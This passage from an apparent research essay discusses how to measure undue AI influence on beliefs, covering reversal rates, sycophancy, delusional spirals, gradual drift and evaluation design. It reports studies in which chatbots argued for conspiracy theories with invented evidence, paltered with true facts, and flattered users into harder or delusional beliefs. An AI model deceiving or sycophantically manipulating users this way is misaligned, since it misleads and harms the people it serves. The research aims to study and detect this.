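| Spread of opinion on US political issues, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Fell by 0.13 | Rose by 0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Fell by 0.31 | No significant change (+0.03) |

Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after people talked with AI as they had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both US political issues (p = 0.02) and rules for AI chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear in the control group, so talking with a chatbot about something else was not enough to produce it.

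However, the table shows that deliberation brought people's views closer together, while talking with AI did not. *DeliberationBench* suggests that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but its data cannot confirm this. The increase in spread after talking with AI was also not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07).

The six models had similar effects on people's views. Yet participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. How much people like a conversation therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it influences them.

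The researchers are cautious about what the benchmark can prove. Experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and the polls go out of date. The team left out immigration because the relevant information had changed too much since the last poll. A model might also give people better information than a poll did, and it would then be wrong to penalise the model for moving them in the opposite direction. In the Cosmos Institute article, the researchers warn developers not to train models to match the polls. They add that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side.

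That last warning applies to any standard based on results. The benchmark includes a proposal to encourage new nuclear plants, so researchers could check whether deliberation moved people in the same direction as the voter. But even if it did, the voter would have changed her mind partly because of five false claims. Someone who weighs good evidence carefully can also reach a false conclusion. Since the benchmark compares averages across many people, it cannot show whether any one of them had good reasons to change.

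### Would the person stand by the change?

A third approach leaves the judgment to the person who changed. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, describes the philosopher John Christman's version. In this version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance also must not be due to something that prevents them from reflecting properly. Christman designed the test for desires and left open whether it applies to beliefs, but it is easy to adapt. The patient could read her transcript, see the risk described both ways and say whether she objects to how the chatbot changed her mind.

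This approach respects people's right to make up their own minds, and it can handle questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a church. It is also more practical with chatbots than with most human persuaders. Philosophers usually have to guess how someone would have reacted to the full story, but here the patient can read it.

A justified change of mind is hard to tell from an undue one because influence can also change the standards by which a person judges that influence. Gorin recounts Mele's story of Beth, an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires psychologists, who brainwash her into valuing hard work and remove the values that held her back. Beth might well be pleased with the result, though she would presumably have been horrified by it before the brainwashing. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun, 1999) argues more generally that people's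 approval of their own desires can itself be a product of indoctrination.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, describe a subtler case. A woman called Cordula uses an app that helps people escape social convention. It prompts her to reflect on her goals, and she eventually stops seeing several old friends so that she can train for a triathlon. She endorses all of this, but Klenk and Hancock still think the app seems to have manipulated her. They point out that one can always ask how she came to endorse her choices, then how she came to accept her reasons for endorsing them, and so on without end.

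The churchgoer has the same problem. After six weeks he may be grateful to the chatbot, but he might have refused to begin if someone had described those six weeks to him in advance. Neither reaction is obviously right, because he hadn't heard the arguments at the start and his later confidence may come from the chatbot. Letting his earlier reaction decide would rule out many good changes, since people often learn things they would rather not have learned.

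People can also approve of a change but object to how it happened. A pianist may love playing and still resent the teacher who bullied her into practising. Researchers should ask separately whether someone still holds the new view and whether they accept how they came to it.

### Four cases, three standards

| Case | Did it work through reasons? | Is the new view better supported? | Would the person stand by it? |
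|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist | Yes, the chatbot answered his evidence with accurate facts | Yes, the theory is false | Probably |
| Voter | Partly, but five of the reasons were false | Possibly, since 25 claims were true | It depends on how much the false claims mattered to her |
| Patient | Doubtful, because the wording may have made the difference | It depends on her values as well as her health | It depends on how she reacts to the 10% figure |
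| Churchgoer | Mostly, though he heard only one side | There is no agreed answer | Perhaps now, but perhaps not beforehand |

Only the conspiracy theorist clearly passes all three. The heart patient's case is harder to judge, because 90% survival and 10% mortality are the same fact. Her doctor might say that fear had stopped her from weighing the risk sensibly and that the more hopeful wording helped. Gorin accepts that this can happen and gives the example of a doctor whose wording helps a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits her own considered judgment. But if the heart patient accepts a 10% risk of death only when it is described as 90% survival, the chatbot has probably exploited a quirk of her thinking.

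The standards leave open whether the voter would have changed sides without the false claims, a question that evidence could answer. Her case is probably closest to the conversations in the persuasion experiments, which also mixed accurate and inaccurate claims.

### What happens when AI argues for falsehoods?

If a method of persuasion works equally well for truths and falsehoods, being persuaded by it is no sign that the new belief is true. Costello and colleagues tested whether this applies to AI persuasion in a 2026 study with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to an AI system that argued for or against the theory. Participants knew they were talking with AI, and in three of the four experiments the median conversation took less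 than six minutes. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| AI system | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
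| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The instructions allowed the systems to invent evidence, except where the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate. When the AI could invent evidence, arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without OpenAI's normal safeguards.

Participants did not seem to notice when the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they thought the AI that promoted conspiracy theories gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one that argued against such theories, and was no more biased. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking with it. Asking people immediately after a conversation whether they had good reasons to change their minds would therefore not expose the deception.

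One notable difference was that arguments against a conspiracy theory produced very large shifts more often than arguments for it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of those who heard arguments in favour moved that far towards it. The groups were about the same size, so roughly seven in ten of these shifts were away from the theory. The fourth experiment, which used newer models, found the same pattern.

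In these experiments the largest changes were mostly corrections, which counts against the assumption that strong influence is more likely to be undue. Part of the difference may come from the scale. The average participant started at 55, which left more room to move down than up, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points. Honest and dishonest conversations also won't be equally common in the real world. But the result gives no reason to treat a large change as a sign of deception.

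What people would say in public differed even more. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. Arguments for the theory had much smaller effects, even though they changed private belief about as much. Claude and Grok each increased the share who would post in favour by about nine points, which was not quite statistically significant. People may want better grounds for a claim before they endorse it publicly. If so, asking whether they would defend a new position in public might reveal more than asking them again how strongly they believe it.

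### Accuracy and corrections

A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments made GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories roughly two thirds less effective, with little change in the effect of its arguments against them. The share of false claims in its arguments for a theory fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of conversations it didn't really argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for it, it was only 64% as persuasive as without the instruction.

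GPT-5.2 behaved like this without the instruction. When it was told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. People who talked with it ended up believing the theory 14 points less on average.

An investigator who checked only whether each claim was true would miss paltering, the practice of misleading with true statements. A chatbot might mention several odd facts about an event and leave out their ordinary explanations. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of conversations in favour of conspiracy theories still raised belief by about 11 points.

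Corrections worked well. When people had heard arguments for a theory, the researchers told them afterwards that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory also went through a correction, and their belief stayed lower afterwards.

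These corrections came immediately, and participants might have reacted partly to learning that the AI had fooled them. They may also have deferred to the second AI as readily as to the first. Above all, they were unsure about their theories from the start, so the experiments don't show whether a correction could undo the reversal of a firm commitment.

### A test for methods and a test for changes

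These results suggest two practical tests. The first measures whether a system's influence depends on the truth:

truth advantage = average shift toward true conclusions ÷ average shift toward false ones

If the conspiracy theories are treated as false, the standard GPT-4o had a truth advantage of about 1.1, meaning it was nearly as persuasive when wrong as when right. Instructing it to be accurate raised this ratio to 2.4. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.7, because it was more persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories than against them. GPT-5.2 has no meaningful ratio because it moved people away from the theories even when told to promote them. This comparison comes close to testing Gorin's idea of influence that fails to track reasons, because it measures how persuasive a system is when the best reasons are against the position it was told to argue.

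The test is of a system rather than a person. The conspiracy theorist heard accurate facts, but a system with a truth advantage near 1 could perhaps have talked him into another false theory the next day. His new belief is well supported, but he was lucky that the system was arguing for something true. If it reliably refused to promote falsehoods, he would have much better reason to trust it, even if he could not check its claims himself. The calculation should therefore include refusals, and researchers should test a system with the instructions and safeguards it has in actual use.

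The second test can be applied to one person's change of mind. Someone corrects the false claims, supplies important facts the chatbot left out and reveals any hidden goal, then asks for the person's view again:

share that survives = change remaining after correction ÷ change before correction

Suppose the voter's support for nuclear power rose from 20 to 64 out of 100. If she scores 58 after learning which five claims were false, she has kept 38 of the 44 points, or 86%, and still supports nuclear power. The false claims evidently mattered little. If she drops to 31, she has kept only 25% of the increase and opposes nuclear power again.

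A low share isn't conclusive, because the voter might be so annoyed at the chatbot that she also rejects its 25 true claims, much as participants in the first experiment ended up below their starting point. Researchers could estimate the size of this reaction by giving other people an equally stern correction of errors that don't affect the argument. A high share isn't conclusive either, because people sometimes keep a belief after forgetting or discounting the reasons for it.

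Both tests work best on factual questions. A system that can argue honestly for and against assisted dying might persuade people equally well in either direction, but that would not make its influence undue, since there are serious reasons on both sides. For the nurse from the earlier example, a correction would have to correct any false figures and add the best arguments the chatbot left out.

The patient only needs to be told that one in ten people die during or after the operation, and to have some time to think about it. The churchgoer needs more, and could talk to a thoughtful member of his church, find out whether anyone designed the chatbot to draw people away from religion, and spend a few weeks without using the chatbot. If he still wants to leave the church after that, it would be hard to call his decision undue, even if his old self would have disapproved.

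## Which undue influence would leave no reversal?

Counting reversals detects influence only when that influence moves people from one side of a question to the other. An AI system can also harden a belief its user already holds, or shift it in steps too small to notice. It can supply an opinion on a question the user had never considered, or lead someone to act against views that haven't changed. Hardening a belief is the biggest problem for this warning sign because it lowers the reversal rate. A chatbot that always agreed with its users would cause no reversals, so it would appear safest by this measure.

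### Agreement that hardens a belief

Suppose the nurse's chatbot takes her side. Every night it tells her that she sees what supporters of assisted dying refuse to see, and that her critics are naive. Her support falls from 5 to 1, and she stops listening to anyone who disagrees. Researchers call the chatbot's behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when the facts don't justify it.

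The broadest evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", or signs that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. They used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to filter out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind. The table combines the study's definitions with the rates in Anthropic's summary of it.

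| Potential for | What counts as severe | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 60 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 70 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 47 |

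More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". The filter also excluded about a tenth of the conversations it should have let through.

These rates are per conversation and can't be converted into a share of users, because the severe cases may cluster among a few people who talk with Claude constantly. The rates also vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

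Claude distorted beliefs far more often by endorsing what the user already suspected, with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain", than by making things up. Most of these conversations escalated. A user might suspect that a colleague was spying on them, have Claude confirm it, and come back with a larger conspiracy for Claude to confirm. A count of reversals would not include these cases, because the user began and ended on the same side.

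User ratings would not have exposed the problem either. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Those with moderate or severe potential of any kind received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's scripts or adopted its value judgments, often with regret. But users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still gave above-average ratings. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but the pattern makes sense because someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to resent its source.

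The researchers could not measure how often Claude harmed anyone, because they saw each conversation in isolation. When Claude confirmed a suspicion, they couldn't tell from the transcript whether the user left more convinced, was already certain, or reconsidered the next day. They found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. They treat both figures as probable underestimates, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Some cases could also be false alarms, because a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may only be polite, and the model that rated the conversations had to judge from the transcript alone whether a belief was false.

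### Does agreement make people more certain?

Experiments can measure hardening directly because researchers know what people thought beforehand. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that short political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that disagreed with people had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused the hardening, while their validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased.

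Those chatbots were unusually agreeable, however. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that the standard models in the same research had no effect on attitudes. Their own experiment gives further reason to doubt that everyday sycophancy hardens people's views. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking with an AI system. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. An AI instructed to be more sycophantic brought them together less, but did not push them apart.

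Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the AI's information and discounted its flattery. This is plausible for decisions that participants had first seen a few minutes earlier. It applies less well to the nurse, who has cared about assisted dying for twenty years and may not want to discount praise for being right.

Hardening is also hard to measure by certainty alone, because greater certainty is a bad sign only if the person has no better grounds for it. In the experiment, participants became more confident in their decisions after talking with the AI, but on tasks with a correct answer they also became more accurate.

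### Delusions that grow over long conversations

Discounting an AI's flattery may get harder as a conversation goes on. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even a perfectly rational person can spiral into a false belief. The person shares a hunch, the AI validates it, and the person returns with a bolder version, which the AI also validates.

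Real transcripts show something similar. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. The study included only people who reported harm, so its figures don't show how common such spirals are. It also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that flattery was the cause, since chatbots flatter many people who never become deluded.

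*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tried to separate the chatbots' influence from the users'. It compared two statistical models of their conversations. In the first, delusional messages from either side made delusional messages from the other more likely. In the second, the chatbots had no influence on the users. The first model fitted the conversations much better, which suggests that the chatbots did more than echo their users, but a better fit does not prove causation. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* notes that people who are already vulnerable may be drawn to heavy chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse.

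Researchers can test the chatbot's part in a spiral without putting anyone at risk. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from 18 of these users up to a certain message and had a newer model write the next reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of cases, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had selected passages where the original replies were bad. When they ran the older GPT-4o again on the same passages, its rate was only 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is still large, and it is a fairer measure of the improvement.

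Some model behaviour was worse in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. A fifteen-minute experiment would not detect a weakness that appears only after hundreds of messages.

### Many small steps

A person can also abandon a firm position so gradually that no single conversation seems responsible. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) define drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift from a person's starting point to a position they would not typically have reached alone. They suggest that people ask narrower questions over time, check less, and take the ease of the conversation as a sign that they are right. Their paper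 sets out a theory and a research programme, so it does not show how often this happens.

Suppose a vegetarian of fifteen years has a score of 85 out of 100 for how strongly she agrees that eating meat is wrong. Once a week she talks with a chatbot about recipes, health and farming, and each conversation lowers her score by 1.5 points. After 30 weeks her score is 40 (85 − 30 × 1.5).

| Conversation | Before | After | What a test of that conversation would show |
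|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 85 | 83.5 | A tiny shift |
| 7th | 76 | 74.5 | A tiny shift, which takes her below the cut-off for a firm position |
| 24th | 50.5 | 49 | A move across the midpoint, but not a firm reversal |
| 30th | 41.5 | 40 | A tiny shift |

The stricter measure of reversal flags none of the 30 conversations. A simple count would include the 24th, but only as a trivial move by someone with no strong opinion. The weekly shift also wouldn't stand out from ordinary variation in her answers. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.7, a single answer typically differs from a person's usual score by 25 × √(1 − 0.7), or about 14 points, which is nine times the weekly change.

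The reversal is obvious from her first and last scores. She went from 85 to 40, far enough to meet the stricter measure if she was firm on both baseline readings and cared about the question. Researchers counting reversals would miss this drift only if they took a new baseline before every conversation. They should keep the original baseline and ask again every month or so. They also need a control group, since some vegetarians would change their minds anyway.

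Chatbots do seem to influence people slightly even when nobody has asked them to. In a 2026 experiment, Frantzi and colleagues had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. They analysed 616 participants, including a control group who recorded their own views without talking to AI. The researchers told some versions of the model which position to hold, but told none of them to persuade.

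| Position given to the model | Average shift relative to the control group, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points toward that view |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points toward that view |
| None | 0.37 points toward "not far enough" |

The last row matters most for drift because the model moved opinion without being told to take a side. One such conversation would reverse few firm positions. A hundred might reverse many more if the effects added up, but the experiment covered only one conversation, and later ones might just repeat arguments the person had already heard. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that hidden persuasion built up over time.

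Frantzi and colleagues also tested whether the pushes came from sycophancy. An AI judge found sycophancy in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the model's position, but it had no detectable link with how far people's opinions moved. This result is uncertain because fewer than a tenth of the conversations lacked sycophancy, leaving few for comparison. People felt more agreement with a sycophantic model, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive. The judge's definition of sycophancy also included softening a disagreement until it hardly challenged the user, which is a milder fault than confirming a delusion.

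Everyday conversations contain plenty of material that could persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five AI models and imaginary users who wanted information or advice. When the models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit.

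This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique, which appeared in 69% of the AI replies, was an appeal to logic, and any explanation that gives reasons could count as one. The audit counted techniques and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so an auditor can't use a rate close to 100% to tell a manipulative model from a helpful one. The mix of techniques is more informative. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that prompted the user to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%. An auditor might therefore learn more by checking whether a chatbot has stopped prompting users to reflect than by counting how often it gives them reasons.

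### Beliefs about questions that are new to the person

Undue influence leaves no reversal when the person had no earlier view on the matter. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether his idea about gravity is original. It tells him the idea is brilliant, and three weeks later he is certain that he has overturned modern physics. He had no view on this before, so his case would not add to a reversal rate.

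Many of the delusions in the transcripts from Moore and colleagues were of this kind. Nine of the 19 people developed new pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. *Characterizing the spiral* describes a typology that distinguishes AI that acts as a "catalyst" for a new delusion from AI that acts as an "amplifier" of an existing one. The two can be hard to separate. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports on a man who used a chatbot to make sense of his experiences after taking psychedelics. The chatbot presented his symptoms as a spiritual awakening, and this idea became a large part of his delusions. The drugs may well have caused the psychosis, but the chatbot seems to have shaped what he believed.

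Researchers could measure new beliefs with a formation rate:

formation rate = people who had no opinion and now hold a firm one ÷ people who had no opinion

Comparing this rate with a control group's would show how many of the new opinions came from the chatbot, but not whether its influence was undue. For factual questions, researchers could count only false beliefs. It is harder to know in advance what to ask, since no survey would have included the nephew's theory of gravity. A follow-up could instead include an open question, such as what people have recently come to believe that their friends would doubt.

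### Acting without a change of mind

Sometimes a chatbot changes what a person does without changing their opinion. Suppose the nurse still firmly opposes assisted dying and asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her MP. The letter says that she could accept legalisation with the right safeguards. She is tired, skims it and sends it. Her score is 5 before and after, but the MP now counts her as open to persuasion.

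In *Who's in Charge?*, the potential for distorted action came mostly from complete scripts, especially for personal relationships. Users asked what to say to a partner or relative, and many appeared to send Claude's words unchanged. Some regretted it at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had sent messages they didn't mean, without necessarily changing their view of the relationship.

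Sycophancy can also affect people's actions without reversing their views. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and try to repair it. Someone who thought they were right both before and after the conversation has not reversed, but they may now never apologise. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the comparison was with an AI instructed not to be sycophantic, so the experiments don't show whether people would have been more willing to make amends without any AI.

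To detect this kind of influence, researchers could ask people about their goals before they talk with the chatbot, record what they then do, and ask a few weeks later whether they would do it again. Regret would be useful evidence, but a lack of regret would prove little.

### Measures to use beside a reversal count

No single measure covers everything, so the reversal rate can still be useful even though it misses all these cases. That holds as long as an evaluation includes the other measures and nobody treats a low reversal rate as proof that a model is safe.

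| What a reversal count misses | What would catch it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened beliefs | Certainty and extremity before and after, with a check on whether accuracy improved | People near the end of the scale have little room to move |
| Delusions in long conversations | Replaying long real conversations and scoring the model's next reply | It tests the model's behaviour, not what users come to believe |
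| Gradual drift | Monthly surveys that keep the original baseline, with a control group | People drop out, and their lives change in other ways |
| New beliefs | The formation rate, with a check on whether the beliefs are true | Researchers don't know in advance what to ask about |
| Actions without a change of belief | Comparing actions with the aims people stated beforehand | Researchers seldom see what people do after a conversation |

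Reversals and hardening are especially worth measuring together, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. Suppose model A reverses eight of every 100 firm opponents who discuss a policy with it and makes five others more extreme, while model B reverses one and makes 30 others more extreme. Model B looks eight times safer if only reversals are counted, but its answers may just be what people want to hear.

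Dependence needs its own measure because it can occur with any of these changes or with none. It was also one of the more informative features of coercive groups. *Who's in Charge?* rated conversations for reliance on Claude and found severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500. Signs included distress at losing access and dismissing help from family or therapists. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other support had collapsed. Distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions all became more likely as reliance increased, though this is only a correlation.

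Dependence is hard to detect in a single conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges. Researchers could follow willing users for several months to see whether they consult fewer people and check less of what the chatbot tells them. They could also ask these users how they find talking to friends, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests that an agreeable chatbot can make being with other people seem like hard work. The nurse might hold the same opinion on assisted dying all year while she gradually stopped discussing it with anyone but the chatbot.

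## How well would an evaluation built on reversals work?

An evaluation built on reversals could show whether an AI system overturns firm positions more often than a human persuader does, and roughly how much more often. It would be bad at identifying which people changed sides because of undue influence, since most reversals have other causes. It would also need thousands of participants, and neither simulated users nor automatic detectors of manipulation can replace them yet.

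The closest published design, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does not measure how firmly people held their positions and includes no group that had a neutral conversation.

### From the first survey to the last

Suppose a government institute wants to test a new model on assisted dying and several other policy questions. The evaluation would take about seven months.

| When | What happens |
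|---|---|
| Week 1 | Recruits give their position on each question and rate how important it is to them |
| Week 4 | They answer again. Those with a firm position join one of three groups at random, have a conversation of about 15 minutes and answer a third time. The researchers then correct anything misleading and ask a fourth time |
| One month later | Participants answer again and report what they have done about the issue |
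| Six months later | They do the same once more |

The first two surveys identify people whose positions are firm by the stricter measure described earlier. The nurse scores 5 and 8 and gives the question the top importance rating, so she continues. Most recruits leave after these two short surveys, which keeps the cost down. Random assignment comes after this selection, so that all three groups contain equally firm people.

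One group talks with the AI, which is instructed to argue against their position. Another talks with a human persuader who has the same task, to measure the effect of ordinary persuasion. The third chats with the AI about something neutral, such as holidays, to measure how many people with firm views reverse them without being argued with. If the AI and the humans both reverse 4% of firm opponents, the AI is about as influential as a human advocate, although it could talk to far more people.

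Weak human persuaders would make any AI look alarming by comparison, so the institute should choose its persuaders before it sees any results. The choice also affects the budget. Hackenburg and colleagues paid randomly recruited laypeople £12 an hour, debaters £30 and professional canvassers £140. A group of 1,900 people, the size worked out below, would need about 440 hours of conversation at 14 minutes each. This would cost roughly £5,300 with laypeople or £62,000 with canvassers, before bonuses and waiting time.

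Researchers could also ask people for their position during the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, did this after every message from an AI persuader. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their position, while the other 40 moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. Surveys taken only before and after the conversation would miss that pattern. But repeated questions may encourage people to stick to their earlier answers, so it would be safer to use them only in a small extra sample.

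The evaluation should record actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. However, the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A test that measured only opinions could wrongly rank models' effects on what people do.

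Researchers could run the correction stage as Costello and colleagues did. They gave a second AI the full earlier transcript, including the first AI's secret instructions, so that it could rebut each false claim.

The correction has to happen on the same day, because if 40% of participants never come back, one given six months later would not reach them. But the follow-ups then measure only what survives correction, so the institute never learns how long an uncorrected reversal would have lasted.

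Finally, experts read transcripts and judge whether the influence was fair. If 4% of the AI group reverse, there will be only a few dozen such conversations, so the experts can read all of them along with a random sample of the others. They should not know which conversations ended in a reversal. If unfair conversations are no more common among the reversals than among the others, reversals are not a sign of undue influence in this model, however many it causes.

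An AI judge could read every transcript, but its verdicts would be less trustworthy. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used to find manipulative cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% on a set of harder ones. On the harder examples, experts' judgments agreed slightly with the AI's (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and no better than chance with laypeople's (−0.05). The institute would need to have several experts rate the same transcripts, and it would need to publish how often they agreed.

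### How much does one reversal prove?

As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 people with firm positions use a chatbot. Undue influence affects 1% of them, or 100 people, and 40% of those people reverse their positions. Of the other 9,900, 5% reverse for ordinary reasons, such as a careless answer or a change in their lives. A stricter measure of reversal might cut the rate to 20% among the unduly influenced and 1% among everyone else.

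| | Simple measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals among the 100 people under undue influence | 40 | 20 |
| Reversals among the other 9,900 | 495 | 99 |
| All reversals | 535 | 119 |
| Share of reversals that are true cases | 7.5% | 17% |

Under the simple measure, 495 of the 535 reversals are false positives. Undue influence makes a person eight times as likely to reverse, but most reversals are still false positives because unaffected people outnumber affected people by 99 to 1. The stricter measure more than doubles the share of true cases, but finds only 20 of the 100 affected people instead of 40.

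For more than half of the reversals to be true cases, undue influence would have to be much more common, affecting over 11% of these users under the simple measure or nearly 5% under the stricter one. Rates that high might be realistic for a chatbot designed to deceive, but they seem unlikely for an ordinary assistant.

Evidence from the transcripts helps much more than a stricter cut-off. Suppose reviewers find a serious falsehood or a hidden goal in 80% of conversations that involve undue influence and in 10% of the rest, and that these rates are the same whether or not the person reversed. Of the 119 people who reversed under the stricter measure, they would flag 16 true cases and about 10 others. Someone who reversed and was flagged would therefore have roughly a 60% chance of being a true case. That would be enough to justify examining the nurse's conversation more closely, but not to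 conclude that the chatbot had influenced her unduly.

### Why compare groups?

Researchers can estimate how many reversals the AI caused by comparing randomly assigned groups, without identifying which ones it caused. Careless answers and ordinary changes of mind occur at about the same rate in each group, so the difference in reversal rates estimates the AI's effect. If 4% of the AI group and 2% of the neutral group reverse a commitment, the AI caused about half of the reversals in its group.

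The comparison works only if enough people in the AI group are exposed to the influence under study. In the invented example, the 10,000 users have 535 reversals, while 10,000 similar people whose chatbot exerts no undue influence have 500. The gap is 35 instead of 40 because five of the people under undue influence would have reversed anyway. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 31, so even with 20,000 people the institute could not be confident that the chatbots differed. A trial works better because everyone in the AI group has the persuasive conversation.

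For the same reason, a trial cannot show how often users encounter such persuasion in ordinary life, so the institute would also need usage data to estimate how many people a model affects.

A difference between the groups also doesn't show whether the influence was undue. The institute has to use the human group and the transcripts to help judge that. If the AI leads twice as many people to reverse their commitments as the debaters do, but experts find its arguments accurate and fair, the difference suggests that the AI is a very good advocate rather than an undue influence.

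### How many people would it take?

Reversals of firm positions are rare, so it takes many people to detect a rise in their number. The usual formula for comparing two rates is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the reversal rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives:

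7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140 people per group

Each group needs 1,140 people who hold firm positions and complete the last follow-up. If 60% return for it, each group has to start with 1,900 such people. If a fifth of recruits hold a firm position on the question, the institute has to recruit 9,500 people for each group, or 28,500 for all three.

| Rates to tell apart | People per group at the last follow-up | Recruits per group | Recruits for three groups |
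|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 8% | 200 | 1,700 | 5,100 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 9,500 | 28,500 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 | 44,100 | 132,300 |

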